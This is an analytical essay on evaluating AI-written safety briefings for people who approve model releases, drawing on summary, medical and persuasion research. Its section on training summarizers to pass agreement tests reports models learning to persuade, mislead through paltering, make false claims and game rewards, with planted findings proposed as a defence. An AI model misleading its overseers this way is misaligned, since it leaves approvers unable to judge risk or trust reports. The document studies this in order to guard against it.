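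| Aid | Key points found, on average |
|---|---|
| Summaries written by people | 9.45 |
| Summaries generated partly by hand | 7.4 |
| Automatic selection of important sentences | 7.2 |
| The same, from an error-filled automatic transcript | 5.05 |
| List of 20 keywords per meeting | 4.25 |

Each group had only ten people, and the only significant difference was between the human-written summaries and the keywords. The human-written summaries also had a separate section for decisions, which suited the task. A briefing writer who knows what the approver has to decide can help in the same way.

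Even with the best summaries, the number of key points people found ranged from one or two to 16 or 17. Many who found few felt they had completed the task, and the correlation between people's own ratings and the judges' counts was only 0.39. Murray and colleagues suggest that someone who has found four or five relevant points may not realize how many more there are. Such an approver has no reason to open the evidence pack, even if it is easy to reach. Asking approvers to list what they don't understand would not catch this, because they don't know what they have missed.

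### A medical trial with a closer design

Doctors who choose a treatment from a summary of the research are in some ways like approvers, because they are professionals using technical evidence to make a decision that can harm someone. In *Using a systematic review in clinical decision making*, Perrier, Persaud and colleagues (2015) planned a trial in which 280 physicians would read either a full systematic review or one of two shortened versions, then say how they would treat a patient in a written case. The researchers would compare the physicians' answers with those of an expert panel.

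The 2015 paper describes a pilot with 56 physicians and a review of drugs that prevent blood clots. The pilot tested whether the full trial was feasible, so the paper does not report how answers differed between the short and full reviews. It therefore can't show whether physicians made the same decision from both.

The pilot shows how hard it is to recruit professionals. The researchers emailed 1,750 physicians, and about 1,300 emails arrived. Only 4.3% of those reached completed the study, even with a payment and up to three reminders. At that rate, Northfield's team would have to reach about 3,700 people to get its 160 readers. The physicians who finished in one session took less than 25 minutes on average, whereas Northfield wants more than a day of each reader's time.

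Small practical faults could also have affected the answers. The website locked out 25 of the 56 physicians after three hours of inactivity, usually because they had left to do other work. The page where physicians explained how they would treat the patient did not show the patient's case, so they had to answer from memory. The researchers planned to fix this before the main trial. A similar fault in a test of a safety briefing could hide a real difference in readers' decisions.

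Perrier and colleagues planned the full trial to look for a 15-point improvement with the shorter versions, expecting 60% of physicians to apply the full review correctly. It would not have tested whether the versions were equivalent. Showing equivalence within 15 points would have required 183 physicians per group, by the formula for two one-sided tests, and the plan allowed for 70 in each shortened-review group.

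### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

The nearest case in AI safety involves Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which discussed how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. METR, which had access to confidential internal data, said in a review published in November that the report understated the acceleration.

METR's reviewers had more evidence than the public and reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's report did, which is a useful warning. The disagreement also shows that such reviews don't always endorse the company's conclusions. METR had broadly supported the conclusions of some of Anthropic's earlier reports, so a sceptic might have wondered whether a reviewer that works closely with the company would ever disagree with it.

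But METR's review can't show how the report affected its readers' decisions, because no group read only the report. Some of the report's readers may have expected a company to understate its progress and adjusted for it. METR's staff are specialists, who might have estimated a faster acceleration than Anthropic did even from the public report alone. In that case, the internal data would explain only part of the disagreement. METR also finished its review about three months after the report came out, when more may have been known about the pace of research.

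METR also judged a claim, whereas an approver has to choose an action. The understatement doesn't affect the decision if the approver would restrict the next model at either rate of acceleration, but it could if the company's rules require new safeguards above a rate that lies between the two estimates.

An add-back test that restores METR's conclusion could show which is the case for a particular decision, such as whether to let the next model do research inside the company with less supervision. METR's conclusion is public, so the readers would not need access to anything confidential.

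## How a bad summary can pass the test, and a good one fail

Matching decisions are good evidence for a summary only if readers of the full evidence decide well and readers of the summary base their decisions on the facts in it. If either condition fails, a bad summary can pass the test or a good one can fail it.

### When both groups are wrong

If readers of the full evidence make the wrong decision, a summary passes the test by leading its own readers to the same mistake. The evidence may mislead everyone, as in February 2026, when Anthropic had not considered the risk from its contractor platforms. Readers may also share a bad habit, like the investors who paid high sales charges regardless of which prospectus they had read.

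A medical trial called BRIEF found agreement on a wrong answer. In *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings*, Alderdice, McNeill and colleagues (2016) gave 813 midwifery students summaries of two systematic reviews. Some students received a scientific abstract and others a plain-language summary. For each review, the students chose which of six statements best described the findings, from "clearly beneficial" to "I do not understand the results".

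One review, on drugs to prevent pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition in pregnancy), had uncertain findings. An expert panel's preferred statement was chosen by 42.7% of students given the abstract and 39.3% of those given the plain-language summary. The 90% interval for the difference (summary minus abstract), calculated from the paper's counts, is about −9 to 2 percentage points. The two formats would therefore pass an equivalence test on correct answers with a 10-point margin, although most students in both groups answered incorrectly.

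The best protection is to include packs whose right answer the team knows. Suppose Northfield's team has 40 of them and takes each group's majority verdict:

| | Full-evidence group right | Full-evidence group wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing group right | 26 | 2 |
| Briefing group wrong | 4 | 8 |

The groups agree on 34 of the 40 packs, or 85%, but both are wrong on eight of those. The briefings probably caused the errors on the four packs that only the briefing readers got wrong. For the eight that both groups got wrong, the team should look at the evidence and at how people read it.

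Planted findings and old cases both have known answers. For example, giving readers a pack that contains the transcripts of Anthropic's April 2026 incident would show whether they could have found the incident earlier.

But old cases include only the problems that someone eventually discovered. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, since a model with a 1% risk of causing harm will occasionally cause it. And if the evidence contains no trace of a danger, as with the contractor platforms, knowing the answer shows that the evidence was incomplete, but no briefing based on that evidence could have warned readers.

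The team must also be careful about what the experts who set the right answer have read. BRIEF's panel used only the summaries, so an answer counted as right if it matched how experts would read the summary. If Northfield's experts read only a briefing, they would miss whatever it left out.

### When the full evidence overwhelms its readers

Suppose Tern's flaw appears only on page 140 of the pack. Many readers are tired by then, and 45% of the full-evidence group approve the flawed version. The briefing reports the flaw on its first page, and only 20% of its readers approve that version. Both groups approve the unflawed version 85% of the time. The briefing fails the equivalence test by a wide margin, even though its readers are right about the flawed version more often.

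*ReSum* (2026) contains a mathematical version of this argument for language models that continue their reasoning from a summary. Under its assumptions, the model does better with the summary whenever the loss from compression is smaller than the gain from removing noise. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about LinkedIn's job recommendations, that joining all the text about a member buries the useful parts in repetition.

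There is little evidence that this happens to people. In the experiments with news stories and articles on endangered animals, readers of the full text were the most accurate. But those texts were at most a few pages long, and the result could well be different for a 180-page pack.

If the team knows the right answers, it should compare accuracy instead of agreement. The briefing passes if the data show that

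$$\text{accuracy with briefing} - \text{accuracy with full evidence} > -\Delta$$

where Δ is the largest loss of accuracy the approver would accept. The team should check this separately for flawed and unflawed agents, because a briefing that frightened everyone into refusing would score 100% on the flawed ones. In the example, the briefing group is 25 points more accurate on the flawed version and equally accurate on the unflawed one. With 80 independent decisions in each group, the lower limits of the one-sided 95% intervals are about 13 and −9 points. The briefing would pass with a 10-point margin on both.

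With a real model, whose flaws nobody knows for certain, the same 25-point gap could mean that the briefing exaggerates. To check, the team could give some full-evidence readers three days instead of one. If their approval rate falls from 45% towards 20%, the original readers were probably overloaded. If it stays at 45%, exaggeration is more likely. This check is expensive, and extra time won't help readers with a finding they can't interpret.

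### When the briefing states the verdict

A summary can lead its readers to the same decision as readers of the full evidence just by stating that decision. A sentence such as "The risk is low and we recommend release" may be enough, even if the rest of the summary is useless.

In BRIEF, Alderdice and colleagues tested the effect of stated conclusions by randomly giving half the students summaries that included the review authors' conclusions and the other half the same summaries without them.

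| Review | Right with conclusions | Right without conclusions | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear findings | 63.3% | 60.5% | 2.8 points (−3.9 to 9.5) |
| Uncertain findings | 44.7% | 37.3% | 7.3 points (0.6 to 14.1) |

Conclusions made a significant difference only for the uncertain review. Students who read its plain-language summary without conclusions did worst, with about 33% right. The conclusions may have helped students understand the findings, or students may have matched the wording to one of the six statements; the trial can't show which. It also used only conclusions that fitted the evidence, so it doesn't show how many students a wrong one would have misled. But a stated conclusion probably has most influence where the evidence is hardest to interpret, which is also where a briefing's writer is most likely to be wrong.

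Researchers who study AI explanations have a similar problem. They often judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer, and an explanation can pass by giving the answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised a score that corrects for this:

1. Measure how often the observer predicts the model's answer from the question alone, and how often from the question and the explanation together. The difference is the explanation's gain.
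2. Check whether the observer can predict the answer from the explanation without the question. If so, the explanation leaks the answer.
3. Calculate the average gain separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then average the two figures with equal weight.

Northfield's team could borrow the idea by adding two groups of readers. One gets the briefing without its recommendation and overall risk rating, and the other gets only those. Suppose the results are as follows:

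| What readers get | Approve the unflawed version | Approve the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | 85% | 25% |
| Whole briefing | 85% | 30% |
| Briefing without its conclusion | 80% | 65% |
| Conclusion only | 86% | 32% |

Readers of the whole briefing make nearly the same decisions as readers of the full evidence, but readers who see only the briefing's conclusion match them just as closely. The facts in the briefing therefore hardly affect the decision. An approver who relied on the briefing would be trusting the AI model's judgement, with little chance of noticing a mistake. The team could confirm this on a fictional pack by adding "The risk is low" to the facts about the flawed version. If approval rises from 30% to 75%, readers are following the conclusion against the evidence.

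Removing the conclusion also has drawbacks. A good conclusion contains information, and readers in BRIEF did worse without one, so a briefing shouldn't fail merely because its conclusion helps. It can also be hard to separate the conclusion from the rest. Hase and colleagues estimated that people's own explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage can defeat the correction. At 97%, half the score would depend on the three explanations in every hundred that don't leak the answer. Deleting the recommendation also doesn't help if the writer has already steered readers by choosing which facts to include.

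### When someone trains the summarizer to pass

A company could also reward its summarizer whenever readers of a briefing agree with the panel that read the full evidence. DecSum already does something similar, with a trained model in place of the panel. The reward does not depend on why readers agree, so the summarizer can earn it by predicting the panel's verdict and writing a case for it.

Suppose it predicts the verdict correctly for 90% of packs, and 95% of readers follow its argument. Compare that with briefings that set out the grounds and let readers decide:

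| Type of briefing | Agreement on the 90% of packs it predicts correctly | Agreement on the other 10% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out the grounds | 82% | 62% | 80% |
| Argues for the predicted verdict | 95% | 5% | 86% |

Training would favour the persuasive briefings, although they mislead nearly everyone on the packs where the prediction is wrong. These are likely to be unusual packs, such as one about an agent that does well on every headline test but shows a serious flaw in a single transcript.

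Nobody appears to have trained a safety summarizer this way, but related experiments show the same pressure. Arora and colleagues trained a small model to summarize LinkedIn members' profiles and job searches. Its reward depended on how well a larger model could predict from the summary which jobs a member would apply for. The summaries quickly grew longer, because extra text raised the reward without making them more useful. The team had to stop that run early, and later used a penalty to keep them to around 150 tokens.

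The best evidence with human readers comes from research on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models. In one, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted effect. With two open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models, it increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average.

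The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to make things up did not significantly increase its persuasiveness. The more persuasive approaches generally included more checkable claims, and the models that included the most tended to be less accurate. A briefing dense with figures could persuade readers in the same way, though the effect might be smaller, because conversations persuaded people more than short written messages did.

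In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of training that rewards users' immediate satisfaction. Their shopping assistant, based on the small model Llama-3-8b, advised customers who wanted a particular feature. When it had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The training also increased the use of true statements to mislead, which they call paltering, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. A briefing that misled readers in this way would pass a factual check.

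A better-known study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), is weaker evidence. It reported that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people but not at the task itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to major bugs in the training setup. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they no longer found evidence for the claim.

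Using AI readers would make the training cheaper but would not remove the incentive to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training models to win votes from simulated audiences raised their vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI advocates argued legal cases before AI judges, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

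A company can also end up exploiting a faulty score without training anything. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that choosing among outputs or revising a prompt can have the same effect. If Northfield tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest agreement, it may just have picked the one that produces the most persuasive summaries.

### Planted findings and hidden packs as a defence

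The simplest rule is to keep agreement scores out of training and use them only in a final test. The test should use packs that the summarizer's developers have never seen, and some should contain planted findings that contradict the headline results. A summarizer that guesses the verdict from the headline results will recommend release, and its readers will approve it, which will reveal the problem. In the example above, agreement on such packs would be 5% for the persuasive briefings and 62% for the others.

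Hidden packs become less useful as they are used to choose between prompts, even if their contents never leak. Suppose Northfield tests 20 prompts on 20 hidden packs, and each prompt has an 80% chance of success on any pack. If the results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one prompt will succeed on 19 or 20 packs by luck. The team should therefore test the chosen prompt again on new packs and tell Northfield only whether it passed.

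Planted findings can become predictable too. If they are always about disabled logs, a summarizer can learn to report disabled logs and still leave out a stolen password. Varying the findings helps, but people can only plant the kinds of flaws they have thought of.

A different reward might reduce the incentive to persuade. *SUMONE* (2026) trained a small model to summarize the working records of AI agents and rewarded it when information from the original could be recovered from the summary. This worked better than basing the reward on a judge's opinion of the summary's quality. Arguing for a verdict doesn't increase this reward. But a five-page summary can't preserve everything in 180 pages, and the reward may favour details that are easy to recover over the one that matters to the approver.

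### When readers agree without understanding

An executive might refuse to release Tern because the briefing mentions a disabled log, without knowing why that matters. The decision matches that of the group who read the full evidence, but the executive may not know how to judge a repair if Northfield proposes one. Barrett and colleagues designed their method to detect this kind of gap in understanding.

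For Tern, the four things a decision-maker must understand would be the argument that it is safe enough, the agent and its surroundings, what follows from a right or wrong decision, and why this is the decision to make at all. The last is a condition for the rest, because someone can understand Tern perfectly and overlook that a limited trial would have been a better option than full release. For each of the four, questions like these could test the five abilities:

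| Ability | What the decision-maker does | Possible question about Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Traces how the main claims follow from the evidence | Why do six tasks out of 1,200 matter? |
| Explain | Retells the argument in their own words | How would you justify the decision to a customer? |
| Predict | Works out the effect of a change | What if a customer lets Tern work unsupervised? |
| Challenge | Finds weaknesses and errors | Which statement in this analysis is false? |
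| Revise | Says what would change the case or the decision | What test result would lead you to approve? |

Some of the proposed tests are demanding. In one, an expert prepares six changes to the system, kept secret until the test, and the decision-maker must predict the effects of at least five correctly or with good reasoning. In another, the decision-maker must find every error an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are.

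The decision-maker also writes a personal statement claiming to understand enough to decide. In it, they separate what they can defend themselves from what they take on trust, and give reasons for the trust. For every gap, they record how much they understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must close the gap, justify relying on someone else, or treat it as a reason not to decide.

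Members of Barrett's team drafted parts of such statements for their fictional robotics company and found gaps in their own understanding, though they had helped build the safety case. One warned that a persuasive safety case can leave people feeling they understand it before they do. But the team had not tried the tests on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether people who pass them make better decisions. The decision-makers would also mark some of the answers themselves.

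### Does understanding matter if the decision is right?

One can object that an approver's job is to make correct decisions with well-calibrated estimates of risk, meaning that harm follows about 5% of the time when they estimate 5%. People rely on weather forecasts without understanding the models behind them. Requiring an executive to master Tern's tests would take up the time the briefing was meant to save, and might only make the executive overconfident.

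Barrett and colleagues accept part of this. Their record of gaps has an entry for anything where "only its result matters", such as the internal architecture of the AI model. The disagreement is therefore about which gaps are harmless.

Calibration would be a good way to judge approvers if they had long records. If each release carries a 2% risk of serious harm, there is an 82% chance that ten in a row will go well. At an 8% risk, the chance is still 43%. Ten successes are therefore weak evidence that an approver who estimates 2% is well calibrated, and a frontier company may need years to accumulate even that many. Until approvers have longer records, their understanding of the evidence is one of the few things an outsider can check.

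Follow-up questions about changed facts could help settle the matter. The team could tell readers who refused Tern that Northfield has repaired the log and repeated the 1,200 tasks without a failure, or that the six failures came from a fault in the testing software. It could tell readers who approved Tern that a customer now wants it to control a power station. Readers would then decide again and say what further result would change their minds. Someone who cares only about decisions can accept these questions, because each answer is another decision to compare between the two groups.

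Here too, readers need to be able to say that the document doesn't tell them enough. *MaxIM* (2026) uses a suitable scoring rule for an AI that answers multiple-choice questions from a summary. A correct answer scores 1 point, "not enough information" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses a third of a point. With four possible answers, random guessing scores zero on average.

The team could then ask the same readers to explain their original decision, and have experts mark the explanations without seeing the readers' other answers. If readers who explain Tern badly handle the changed cases as well as those who explain it clearly, the objection is largely right, and an approver could skip the explanations. If they do much worse, the original match hid a weakness that would matter as soon as the facts changed.
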